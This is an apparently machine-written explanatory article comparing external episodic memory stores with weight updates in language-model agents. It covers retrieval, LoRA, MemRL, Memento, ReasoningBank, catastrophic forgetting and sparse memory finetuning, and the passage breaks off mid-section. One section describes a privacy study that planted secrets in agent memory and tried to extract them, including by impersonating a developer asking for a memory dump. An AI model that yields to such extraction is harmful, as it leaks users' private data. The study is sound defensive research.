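# Explicit Episodic Memory and Learned Weights in Language Model Systems

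## What a stored episode changes and what a weight update changes

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. What it learned is in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers normally don't change the weights after releasing a model, so a conversation leaves no trace in it. This hardly matters for answering single questions, but it matters a good deal for agents, which are systems that let a model run commands, look at the results and choose the next step, often over many sessions in the same setting. An agent that retains nothing between sessions is liable to repeat its mistakes.

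Developers can keep past experience outside the model or in its weights. The software around the model can save a record of what happened and include it in the model's input later, or further training can change the weights.

### The basic terms

An episode is one bounded run of a system on a task, including what the system saw, what it produced and how the run turned out. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write it as a trajectory in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, $\tau = (s_0, o_0, a_0, s_1, o_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment, $o$ is what the agent observes of that state, $a$ is the action the agent takes, and $T$ is the step at which the task ends. An episode that developers generate during training to score and learn from is called a rollout.

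The context window is the text a model can take in at one time, including the instructions, the conversation so far, tool output, and any other text the software adds. Its length is limited and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each new session starts with a fresh window. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that longer windows don't replace a separate memory, because they still don't store information across sessions or provide a way to delete it or control access to it.

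Retrieval means choosing saved records for the current task and placing them in the context window. It usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. The software computes an embedding for each record and for the new task, then fetches the few records whose embeddings are closest to the task's. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes databases searched this way as the dominant form of external memory in current agents.

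Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. The trainer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536. An engineer can store this pair, called an adapter, in its own file and attach or remove it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

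### The two routes as formulas

With an explicit store, the system computes

$$y = \pi_\theta([x;\, M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the text of the present task and $M(x)$ is the text of the records that retrieval selects for it from the store $M$. The brackets and semicolon mean that the software puts one after the other in the context window. $\pi$ is the model, seen as a policy, meaning a rule that leads from an input to an output; $\theta$ stands for all its weights; and $y$ is what comes out, such as an answer or a command. (Strictly, the model produces probabilities and the software samples $y$ from them.) Learning, on this route, is a change in $M$. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives nearly the same equation, with an extra term for the agent's current state.

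With a weight update, the trainer computes

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D)$$

and from then on the system answers with $y = \pi_{\theta'}(x)$. $D$ is the training data, which may come from past episodes. $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs fit $D$ badly. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up, and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The new weights $\theta'$ replace $\theta$. Reinforcement learning has the same shape, except that the step goes up the gradient of expected reward. With LoRA the step alters only $A$ and $B$.

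Some researchers call this pair non-parametric and parametric memory, others call it external and internal memory, and *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) calls it in-context and in-weight learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) suggests withholding the saved record to test what remains. For an agent that learns only through its store, the paper writes $\theta_t = \theta_0$, meaning that the weights at session $t$ are those of the first session. Such an agent may have improved a lot, but it loses that improvement without the record.

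### One lesson, followed down both routes

Suppose a coding agent changes a payment module in a company's repository and runs the test suite. Fourteen tests fail with a database-lock error. After some failed attempts to fix this, the agent reruns the suite with the `--serial` flag, which runs the tests one at a time, and all of them pass.

On the first route, the software saves a record of the run: the task, the commands, the error message, the command that worked, the date and the version of the code. This takes moments and needs only one occurrence. Two weeks later, somebody asks the agent to add a currency field to the invoices and check that nothing has broken. The software embeds the request, finds the saved run near the top of the results, and pastes it into the context window. The model now has the information that the test suite needs the flag, and includes it on the first attempt.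 If somebody instead asks only to "tidy up the invoice code", the embedding may be closer to other records, in which case the saved run is not pasted in and has no effect on what the model does.

If the engineers later give each test its own database, the flag becomes useless and slows the suite down. Someone can correct the lesson by editing or deleting the record, and the next task reads the new version. But if a model has already written a general note from that record, the note remains, and someone has to find it too.

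On the second route, a trainer has to turn the episode into training data, such as a set of prompts about work in this repository, each paired with the correct test command. A single small step on one example would usually change the model's behaviour very little, so the trainer writes variants and takes many steps. Alternatively, the agent attempts many tasks in the repository and earns a reward whenever the tests pass, which teaches it to use the flag if some of the rollouts happen to try it. After training, the agent reads nothing extra on later tasks. It is now as likely to use the flag when asked to tidy up the invoice code as it is on the other request, because no search has to succeed first. But it may also use the flag in a different repository where the test runner doesn't support it.

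When the flag becomes useless, the trainer can't remove the lesson from the weights by deleting a line of text. The trainer can train the model again on examples without the flag and check what else has changed, or go back to an earlier copy of the weights and lose everything the model has learned since. If the lesson has its own adapter, removing the adapter is enough.

The episode also contained details the agent didn't need at the time, including that the tests share one database. The problem of latent learning is whether a system can use such a detail when a later question depends on it. Storing the episode and updating the weights may not work equally well for this.

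### Write logs, raw episodes and condensed memories

People use the word "memory" for quite different records of the same event, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A raw episode is a step-by-step record of a run, including the first test command, the fourteen failures, the false starts, the flag, and the pass. A condensed memory is what a model writes from one or more episodes, such as "Run this repository's tests with `--serial`." A write log is a record of changes to the store that the software generates without a model. For example, it might show that the software created record 118 from run 52 on 4 March, then merged records 118 and 131 into record 140 on 19 March and deleted the originals.

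The log in this example shows that the note in record 140 came from run 52, and when, but it contains nothing about databases. Checking whether the note is right requires the raw episode, which the software has deleted. The note gives a later agent an instruction without the reason for it, so someone who read only the note couldn't tell that separate databases had made it obsolete. A model's first-person account of how it has changed is also a condensed memory, even if it has dates and looks like a log.

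Formal descriptions of agent memory can accommodate raw episodes, condensed memories and write logs. Hu and colleagues divide memory into three operations. Formation turns what the agent has just produced into candidate memories, evolution merges and discards them, and retrieval fetches them. The simplest kind of formation appends every observation unchanged, which gives raw episodes. More elaborate kinds extract whatever looks useful, which gives condensed memories. A write log would list when formation and evolution ran and what they ran on. Huang and colleagues describe designs that keep a running summary next to a chronological "ledger" of events, but the agent edits both, so despite its name the ledger is not a write log in the sense used here.

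### How the routes compare

| Property | Explicit store | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of writing | One save after one episode | A training run, usually over many examples |
| Cost of reading | A search, plus room in the context window for what it returns | Nothing beyond running the model |
| Capacity | The store can keep growing; what one task can use must fit in the window | The number of weights sets the limit |
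| Interference | Records leave each other intact, but a stale or irrelevant one can mislead the model | New training can overwrite or distort older knowledge |
| Reversibility | Edit or delete the record and anything derived from it | Retrain, restore old weights, or detach an adapter |
| Source tracking | A record can carry its date, run and author | Nothing in the weights links a behaviour to the example behind it |

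Several of these entries need a qualification. For reading, *Memory in the Loop* (2026) compares context to rent because the system processes every token in the window again at each step, whereas a fact in an external store adds work only when the system fetches it. That is true of facts that stay in the store, but once the system fetches a record into the window, it must process that text again at each step too. Huang and colleagues add that searching slows an agent down, more so over many turns, and that storage and indexing take more resources as the store grows.

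For the same reason, the store's open-ended capacity has drawbacks as well as benefits. According to Dorovatas and colleagues, either the records accumulate without limit, or the system compresses them so much that it risks losing something critical.

Interference in the weights is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights contribute to many different outputs, so a change that improves one output can make others worse. Trainers can limit the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones, or by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Dorovatas and colleagues still count forgetting among the problems that make continual training hard.

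In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores strongest and parametric memory weakest on reversibility and source tracking. They are rating designs, so a particular store merits the rating only if it was built to keep sources and deletion records. An adapter trained on a single lesson would be about as easy to remove as a file. If one adapter is trained on a hundred lessons at once, however, removing a single lesson is difficult for the same reason it is in the full model, although fewer weights are involved. Han and colleagues therefore treat LoRA as a memory mechanism only where the system also has rules for writing, retrieving and rolling back.

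### Where the distinction comes from

The terms "episodic memory" and "semantic memory" come from psychology. In 1971 Endel Tulving helped to organise a conference in Pittsburgh where three papers on language used the new term "semantic memory". He noticed that this differed from the kind of memory psychologists had studied since the 1880s, which he named "episodic memory" in a 1972 chapter. Episodic memory is memory for personal events and their relations in time and space, while semantic memory is organised knowledge about words, concepts and rules. For example, remembering the afternoon when the tests failed uses episodic memory, and knowing what a test is uses semantic memory. Tulving took the word "episodic" from a philosophical book that mentioned "nonepisodic memory", and he later wrote that the distinction itself "was not at all original".

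The argument for having two learning systems came later, from neuroscience and neural networks together. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) starts from amnesia. The patient known as HM had surgery that removed large parts of his hippocampal system, a group of connected regions deep in the brain. Afterward he could form almost no new memories of events, and he had lost those from the weeks and months before the surgery. His intellect was intact, and his older memories seemed to be too. Patients with such damage can still learn a skill like tracing a figure in a mirror over several sessions of practice. They can also judge as well as anyone whether a new item follows the same hidden grammar as a list they have studied.

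Experiments on animals showed that memories change over time. In one, rats learned to fear a place where they had received shocks. Their later behaviour was at chance if experimenters damaged the hippocampal system within a day, but much better if the damage came later. This result rules out the idea that the brain makes a short-lived copy and a lasting copy at the outset and both simply fade, because animals left with only the lasting copy would then do worse after a longer delay.

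McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampal system stores an event quickly, then repeatedly reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In their account, each reinstatement slightly changes the connections there, and old memories rest on the sum of these changes. They base their explanation for this slow learning on artificial networks, which discover the structure that many items share if they learn each item gradually and interleaved with the others. Training a network quickly on one new item disrupts that structure. They conclude that the neocortex has to learn slowly while another system stores the single event. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) restate the theory and trace part of it to earlier ideas of David Marr.

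Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list five properties of episodic memory that an agent could use: it lasts, it can be reasoned about explicitly, it forms after a single exposure, it concerns a particular instance, and it keeps the context. They find that no existing method has all five. Methods that extend the context window lack only lasting storage. Efficient fine-tuning provides lasting storage and explicit reasoning but lacks the other three properties. Ordinary retrieval does not keep the context, and it is doubtful on single exposure and particular instances.

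The analogy is imperfect because Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory concerns what a memory is about, while the distinction between store and weights concerns where a system keeps it. Xu and colleagues pair "episodic" with the external store and "semantic" with the weights, which is fair as a rule of thumb. But a store can hold a general rule, and weights can reproduce a particular passage word for word.

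A more important difference is that in the 1995 theory every reinstatement alters the neocortex, whereas a model with fixed weights can read the record about the flag any number of times without changing. The lesson reaches the weights only if someone builds a training process to put it there, and people who build such processes tend to be careful about comparing them to the brain. *EVAF* (2026), which presents a system that writes selected memories into LoRA weights, is inspired by the theory but disclaims any mapping of its parts to hippocampus or cortex. Han and colleagues likewise call retrieved episodes engineered records, and treat compression and deletion as policy choices with no direct counterpart in sleep or biological consolidation.

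Psychologists have also moved on from the 1972 definition. Tulving recounts in *Episodic Memory* how the concept came to include the self, a subjective sense of time, and what he called autonoetic consciousness, roughly the awareness of having lived through the event oneself. A database row with a date and a task description comes close to the early definition, but it doesn't show whether a system meets the later one.

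## The case for keeping experience in an explicit store

An agent's behaviour depends on its weights and on the text in its context window, so two copies of one model can behave like different agents if they start from different text. Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, therefore argues for "learning in token space", in which developers can improve an agent by revising its stored text after each task, without changing its weights. Letta has a commercial interest in this argument, but most of its claims are specific enough to test.

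### Letta's argument

Letta's argument is mainly practical. Anyone can open a text memory, read what the agent has recorded and correct it, whereas finding a fault in a weight update takes systematic testing. Being able to read a memory doesn't show that it explains what the agent did, however. Text can also move to another model, but a developer who fine-tunes a lesson into one model's weights has to start again when switching to a new model. To make the agent forget something, Letta says, developers can "just delete the tokens". Software can also save a version of the memory before each change, so developers can compare versions and restore an earlier one.

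To store experience in weights, a provider with millions of users would have to train a separate model for each of them or mix their private data in one shared model, which might then reveal one user's data to another. Text can also capture more from a single episode, because a note can record what went wrong, while reinforcement learning usually reduces an attempt to one number.

The argument about versions is weaker than it looks. Letta points out that modern models are too large to save in full after every update, but a LoRA adapter is a small file that a developer can save each time. Letta's better objection is that developers design adapters to be trained and tested offline, and when an agent learns all day, nobody has time to check whether the latest update broke something. But a bad note can also break something, and an old version helps only after someone notices the problem.

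Letta acknowledges that text memory has limits. It calls a growing pile of raw records a poor approximation of learning and warns that summarising can drop important details without notice. It also concedes that weights are more efficient, and expects that agents will eventually train on their own text memories. Until then, the store's usefulness depends on how well a system chooses and writes its memories.

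### Learning which memory to use

Ordinary retrieval fetches the records most similar to the current task, but a similar record may not help. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory a running score so that the system can learn which ones help.

Each memory in MemRL is a triplet $(z, e, Q)$. The intent $z$ is an embedding of the request the agent was working on. The experience $e$ is what the agent did. The utility $Q$ is a numerical estimate of how well tasks turn out when $e$ is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe $e$ as a raw solution or trajectory, but their system has a model summarise each new run before saving it, which means many stored experiences are summaries.

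Retrieval has two phases. The software first compares the new request with the stored intents, drops those below a similarity threshold and keeps the closest five or ten, depending on the benchmark. If none passes the threshold, the model works without memory. The software then ranks the remaining candidates by

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\hat{Q}$$

where the hats mean that it has put similarity and utility on a common scale. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which did best in the experiments, the two count equally. The top three or five memories go into the prompt.

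When the task ends, the agent receives a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, and the software updates each memory that was in the prompt:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

For example, under the paper's settings, the record about the `--serial` flag starts with a value of 0 and is updated with a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.3$. If the agent retrieves the record and the tests pass, the reward is 1, so the new value is $0 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0) = 0.3$. A second success raises it to $0.3 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.51$. If the next task fails with a reward of −1, the value drops to $0.51 + 0.3 \times (-1 - 0.51) = 0.057$, which removes almost everything the two successes added.

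Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected value of $Q$ approaches the average reward if the model and the mix of tasks stay fixed, but $Q$ itself keeps fluctuating. For example, a memory that leads to success four times out of five has an average reward of 0.6, and by the paper's variance formula its score varies around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.34. A few unlucky failures can therefore push a good memory's score below a mediocre one's.

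Assigning credit is also difficult because all the memories in the prompt receive the same reward. A useless note therefore gains value whenever it accompanies a good one, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Obsolete records can also keep high scores. Once each test has its own database, the flag only slows the suite down, but the tests still pass, so the record about the flag keeps its high score if the reward depends on passing.

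Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, train a small neural network to do the choosing. Their agent answers research questions: GPT-4.1 plans the work, and another model carries out the steps with search engines, code and other tools. After each task, the software saves a case consisting of the task, the plan and whether the agent succeeded. A basic version of Memento retrieves the cases with the most similar tasks. In the learned version, a two-layer network takes the present task $s$ and a stored case $c$ and computes $Q(s, c)$, an estimate of the probability that the agent will succeed with that case in its prompt. Training reduces the loss

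$$L = -r \log Q(s,c) - (1-r)\log\big(1 - Q(s,c)\big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the network gave a case 0.6 and the agent then succeeded, the loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, and training nudges the estimate up. If the agent failed, the loss is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, and training pushes the estimate down harder. For the next task, the software puts the highest-scoring cases into the planner's prompt.

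Memento updates only the weights of a selector small enough to retrain as the agent works, and leaves the language model unchanged. MemRL keeps one number per memory, whereas Memento's estimate depends on both the task and the case, so the same case can rank high for one sort of question and low for another.

### Learning what to write down

Good selection is of limited use if the records are badly written. Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, borrow a procedure from reinforcement learning to write better ones. In the original procedure, known as GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage

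$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

which compares its reward with those of the whole group, $\mathbf{r}$. If two of five attempts are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82, and training adjusts the weights to favour the correct ones.

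Training-Free GRPO keeps the repeated attempts and the scoring but replaces the number with text. The model first summarises each attempt step by step. Then, given all the summaries for a problem, the correct answer and the current library of lessons, it explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and suggests changes to the library. The system skips any problem where every attempt earned the same reward, because there is nothing to compare. At the end of the batch, the model turns all the suggestions into a final list of edits, which can add, modify, merge or delete lessons. The revised library is included in the prompts for the next round of attempts.

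One of the resulting lessons is to check that a geometric solution lies on the segment itself and not on its extension. Cai and colleagues show the agent working on a problem about two rectangles. Without the library, it answered about 106.9. With the library, it found two candidates, 104 and 294, rejected 294 because the segment was only 107 long, and correctly answered 104.

The method works best with correct answers to compare against, but most tasks in real use don't come with them. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) works without them. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded, then writes several short memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. The items record strategies from successful runs and warnings from failed ones. The software retrieves items by similarity and adds new ones without any merging. The weak point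 is the judging, because a misjudged run puts misleading lessons in the store.

### How much the memories add

The table gives scores in per cent. The middle column matters most for judging these methods because it gives the same model's result with a simpler use of text.

| System and task | No memory | Simpler alternative | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL, new coding tasks | 48.5 | 47.9 (similarity search) | 50.8 |
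| MemRL, new operating-system tasks | 67.3 | 71.3 (similarity search) | 74.6 |
| MemRL, new database tasks | 84.1 | 92.0 (similarity search) | 94.2 |
| MemRL, new tasks in a simulated household | 83.6 | 95.0 (similarity search) | 97.9 |
| Memento, research questions, round 1 | 78.7 | 79.8 (similarity search) | 80.5 |
| Memento, research questions, round 5 | 84.5 | 84.9 (similarity search) | 85.4 |
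| Training-Free GRPO, AIME 2024 mathematics | 80.0 | 79.8 (lessons written without practice) | 82.7 |
| Training-Free GRPO, AIME 2025 mathematics | 67.9 | 67.3 (lessons written without practice) | 73.3 |
| ReasoningBank, web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 (raw episodes) | 48.8 |
| ReasoningBank, web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 (raw episodes) | 53.9 |
| ReasoningBank, web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 (raw episodes) | 46.3 |

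For MemRL, plain similarity search accounts for about two thirds of the average gain on new tasks, and the learned scores account for the rest. The next-best memory system, MemP, averaged 76.6%, compared with 79.4% for MemRL. Zhang and colleagues also had agents repeat the same tasks ten times. On average, agents with MemRL solved 79.8% of the tasks at least once, but agents without memory solved 74.3% when given ten independent attempts, so a good part of that result comes from trying again.

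Memento's headline results look much larger than those in the table. It scored 87.9% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, but it had three attempts per question and a case bank that Zhou and colleagues had built on those same questions. With that case bank, it scored 79.4% on the separate test set. On seven sets of research questions, its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was 66.6, while the best system trained by reinforcement learning reached 51.8. But the trained system used a model with 7 billion parameters while Memento used GPT-4.1, and Memento scored 59.9 even without its case memory. The steady climb from round 1 to round 5 isn't good evidence for the memory either, because the version without it climbed slightly further.

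The middle column is more favourable to Training-Free GRPO. Lessons that the model made up without attempting any problems didn't help, so the improvement came from practice rather than from having advice in the prompt. The practice took three passes over 100 problems and cost about $18. The same method raised the score on WebWalkerQA, a web search benchmark, from 63.2% to 67.8%. The gains in mathematics shrank to a point or less without the correct answers.

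ReasoningBank has the clearest result of the four. It beat agents without memory by 4.6 to 8.3 points and took up to 16% fewer steps, while raw episodes added less than two points. Letting the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing lessons added another two to three points. Ouyang and colleagues also report that it outperformed the alternatives on software repair and on a second web benchmark. One round of condensing therefore seems to help on tasks like these. ReasoningBank never rewrites old items, so its results don't measure the damage that repeated rewriting can do.

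Zhang and colleagues paired easier benchmarks with weaker models to leave room for improvement, so MemRL's gains may be smaller for an agent that already succeeds at most of its tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also test portability. They built a memory with Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and gave it unchanged to three other models. Qwen3-235B rose from 15.0% to 53.1%, Gemini 3 Flash from 34.7% to 58.3%, and GPT-5.2 from 35.4% to 57.1%. They take this as a sign that the memory captures ways of solving problems that any model can use. But the three models were answering the same questions used to build the memory, and elsewhere the paper attributes the gain on this exam to memorising particular solutions. The scores fit that explanation better. Despite their different starting points, all three models finished within four points of the 57.0%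 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached, as one would expect if they were mostly reading stored answers. The experiment confirms that a text memory works in a different model, as Letta claims, but it is poor evidence that skill transfers with it.

### Memory in deployed agents

Memory in shipped products can be much simpler than these designs. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two plain-text mechanisms for Claude Code, a coding agent. Users write instructions, such as coding standards or notes on the project's structure, in files named CLAUDE.md. Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, from the user's corrections and from what it learns while working, including build commands and debugging insights. The `--serial` flag would go in auto memory.

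The software loads instructions and auto memory into the context window at the start of each session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of auto memory. It loads text within that limit without a search that could miss something. Auto memory is separate for each working copy of a project, while instructions can apply to a project, a user or a whole organisation. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude treats both as context, not as enforced configuration. A user who needs to block an action for certain has to set up a hook, which is software that runs before the agent uses a tool.

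Letta names one product that learns by updating its weights, the model that suggests code completions in the Cursor editor. The model's developers keep training it on users' reactions to its suggestions. This improves the suggestions for everyone, but the model doesn't learn from each user's project to help that user in particular. Completing a few lines of code is also a narrow task.

### Missed memories, growing stores and skills

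A stored lesson is useless if the software fails to retrieve it, as could happen with the request to "tidy up the invoice code". MemRL's scores can't solve this, because they only reorder the memories that similarity search has already found. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps less when tasks are dissimilar. Memento's network can score every case in the bank, so it could in principle find a useful case with different wording, but in the experiments it beat similarity search by at most a point. Training-Free GRPO avoids the search by putting its whole library in every prompt, which works for a few dozen lessons but would not work for a hundred thousand.

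As a store grows, it develops the opposite problem of holding too many plausible records. Researchers on case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that solves problems by adapting past solutions, had identified this by 1993 as the swamping problem, in which the effort of searching a large store can outweigh the benefit of its contents. Zhou and colleagues found that retrieving one case gave most of the benefit, four worked best, and 32 did slightly worse than four. MemRL also did best with a moderate number of memories. But a larger store needn't hurt performance if its contents are easy to tell apart. When Zhang and colleagues merged the memories for operating-system and database tasks, the database score didn't change and the operating-system score fell by 0.4 points.

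The text also costs money every time the model reads it. Cai and colleagues estimate that their system costs about $0.02 per mathematics problem, compared with $0.005 for a smaller model that cost about $10,000 to train. At those prices, the trained model becomes cheaper overall after roughly 665,000 problems if there is enough work to keep its servers busy, so the text is cheaper for a service with little traffic.

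The most serious objection is that some skills may not fit into text. A note reminding a model to check its solutions can't make it good at algebra. Results from Cai and colleagues point this way. Their library raised Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, from 29.1% to 33.5% on the 2024 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised another model of the same size, Qwen2.5-32B, from 29.6% to 67.0%. The comparison isn't fair, because the models differ and the training used far more data and money, but the gain was more than eight times as large. The library also lowered the score of a model called QwQ-32B on web searches from 27.5% to 25.5%, which means little because the difference is one question out of 51.

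Training gave the model its skill but made it worse at web searches, where its score fell from 31.9% to 18.3%. An agent with fixed weights can use one library for mathematics and another for the web, and neither interferes with the other.

### Deleting a memory and its copies

Letta's claim that deleting a record is enough to forget it holds for a store that contains only original records. Most of the systems above also write summaries or lessons, which may contain the same information. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such copies.

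Chen and colleagues planted invented secrets, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in long chat histories and ran the conversations through a memory system. Depending on the setting, the system stored the user's messages unchanged, extracted key facts, or wrote a one-sentence summary of each session. The researchers tried to get the secret out of the agent by asking for it directly, by asking what it remembered about the user, and by posing as a developer who needed a dump of the memory. They tried again after deleting the secret in several ways.

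With only raw messages in the store, the agent running on Gemma 3 12B revealed the secret in 79% of cases before deletion and in none afterwards. When the store also held key facts extracted from the messages, it revealed the secret in 21% of cases, and deleting only the original message left that rate unchanged. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same result. The rate before deletion was lower with key facts because they often omitted the secret, but any secret they did include remained after the message was deleted. The rate fell to zero when the procedure also rewrote the extracted facts from the cleaned messages, removed them, or replaced the secret in them with a redaction mark.

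The deletion test covered only 50 conversations and counts a leak only when the agent repeats the string exactly. A real request to forget is more likely to concern an illness or a divorce, which a summary can express in many ways, so a system could pass this test and still retain the fact. Chen and colleagues note this, and have not yet tested what remains in caches and embeddings.

Complete deletion is possible only if the software can trace which texts came from which record. A write log makes this possible. If the log shows that record 140 replaced records 118 and 131, a request to delete what was in 118 can be applied to 140 as well. Tracing is harder in a system like MemRL, where an agent reads a memory and completes a task, and the system then saves a summary of that run as a new memory. A misleading lesson can spread this way, and deleting the original record leaves the memories derived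 from it in place. If developers train models on these memories, as Letta forecasts, the weights will contain another copy that editing the store cannot remove.

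## The case for writing experience into the weights

In the comparison above, reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores far more than a library of written lessons did. The comparison was uneven, but it illustrates the main reason to write experience into the weights. Skill at algebra probably consists of many small adjustments to how a model reads a problem and picks its next step, and a few pages of advice seem unlikely to replace them.

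### What a store leaves undone

A lesson in the weights needs no retrieval step, whereas a system that relies on stored text can fail because a search misses the right record or a summary omits an important detail. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* that even when the right text reaches the context window, the model still has to find it among tool output and repeated dialogue and apply it correctly.

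Training can also combine more episodes than retrieval can. A thousand saved runs may share a pattern that isn't obvious in any single run, and retrieving the four most similar runs won't reveal it. In training, every run adjusts the same weights, so what the runs share accumulates while their accidental details tend to cancel out. McClelland and colleagues gave the same explanation for slow learning in the neocortex.

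Long contexts also use a lot of memory. For each token in the window, a model keeps intermediate results in the KV cache. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out that this cache can quickly outgrow the weights. They conclude that continuously learning systems have to move information out of tokens and into weights. Both work at Baseten, which sells infrastructure for AI models.

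Engram, a startup founded by Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, trains adapters on a team's documents and conversations so that each team has its own model. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview, Biderman imagines an AI lab with a week to prepare for a mathematics olympiad. He thinks the lab would train a model on the material, because training integrates ideas better than a catalogue of textbooks would. He also claims that a trained model can need 100 times fewer tokens because it doesn't have to reread everything. The founders have a commercial interest in these claims and gave no measurements for them. They don't propose abandoning external notes, and Biderman concedes that facts that change all the time are hard to put into weights.

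### Forgetting in a model with two weights

The best-known objection is catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even in a model with two weights. The model multiplies its two inputs by $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. In task A the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at 1, so the model already solves task A.

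Suppose training now uses only task B. Its second input is 0, so only $w_1$ affects the error. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.25, the first step moves $w_1$ from 1 to 2. The answer to task B improves from 1 to 2, but the answer to task A rises from 2 to 3. Training stops when $w_1$ reaches 3. The answer to task B is then correct, but the answer to task A has risen to 4.

The model could solve both tasks with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$. Training on task B alone can't find this solution because the loss on task B's data doesn't reflect errors on task A. Alternating between the tasks would find it. Another option would be to give task B its own weight and train only that weight.

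LoRA trains far fewer parameters but doesn't avoid the problem, because it adds the product $BA$ to a weight matrix that every input passes through.

### Changing only the weights a fact needs

Replay, which alternates between old and new material, becomes harder as the old material grows. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues therefore tried giving new facts their own weights in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). (Lead author Jessy Lin co-founded Engram.) In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, a memory layer with a million slots replaces one ordinary layer. Each slot has a key and a value, both trainable. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four parallel lookups, and mixes their values into its computation.

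Because a token touches so few slots, a trainer can change some of them and leave the rest alone. But changing every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, since some of those slots also help with grammar or other general work. Lin and colleagues therefore rank each slot $i$ by a formula from document search:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

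Here $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch of training text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and $b(i)$ is how many of them use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot used in all of them gets a factor of $\log(1001/1001) = 0$ and never changes. A slot used in only nine gets $\log(1001/10) \approx 4.6$. For single facts, the trainer changes only the 500 top-ranked slots in each step.

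Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each batch with paraphrases of one fact. The model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates, which taught the new facts at least as well. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could match the sparse method on the new material, but only by forgetting much more.

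The sparse method used a different optimiser from the other two, but it still forgot less when all three used the same one. Most existing models have no memory layers, which is a larger practical obstacle. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already pretrained models and also reports little forgetting.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Even if a model keeps its old abilities when it learns a new fact, the fact may not be useful, and the model may lose it when it learns the next one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill, 2026) tested both usefulness and retention. The results are less encouraging than the argument O'Neill had made five months earlier for moving information into weights.

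The study uses 247 invented facts, mostly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and LoRA adapters. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradict what the model would otherwise expect, so it can't answer from general knowledge. Each fact has five types of question. Depending on the type, the original model gets 1–7% right without the fact in its prompt and 75–99% with it. The second range is the reference for how well a model could use the fact.

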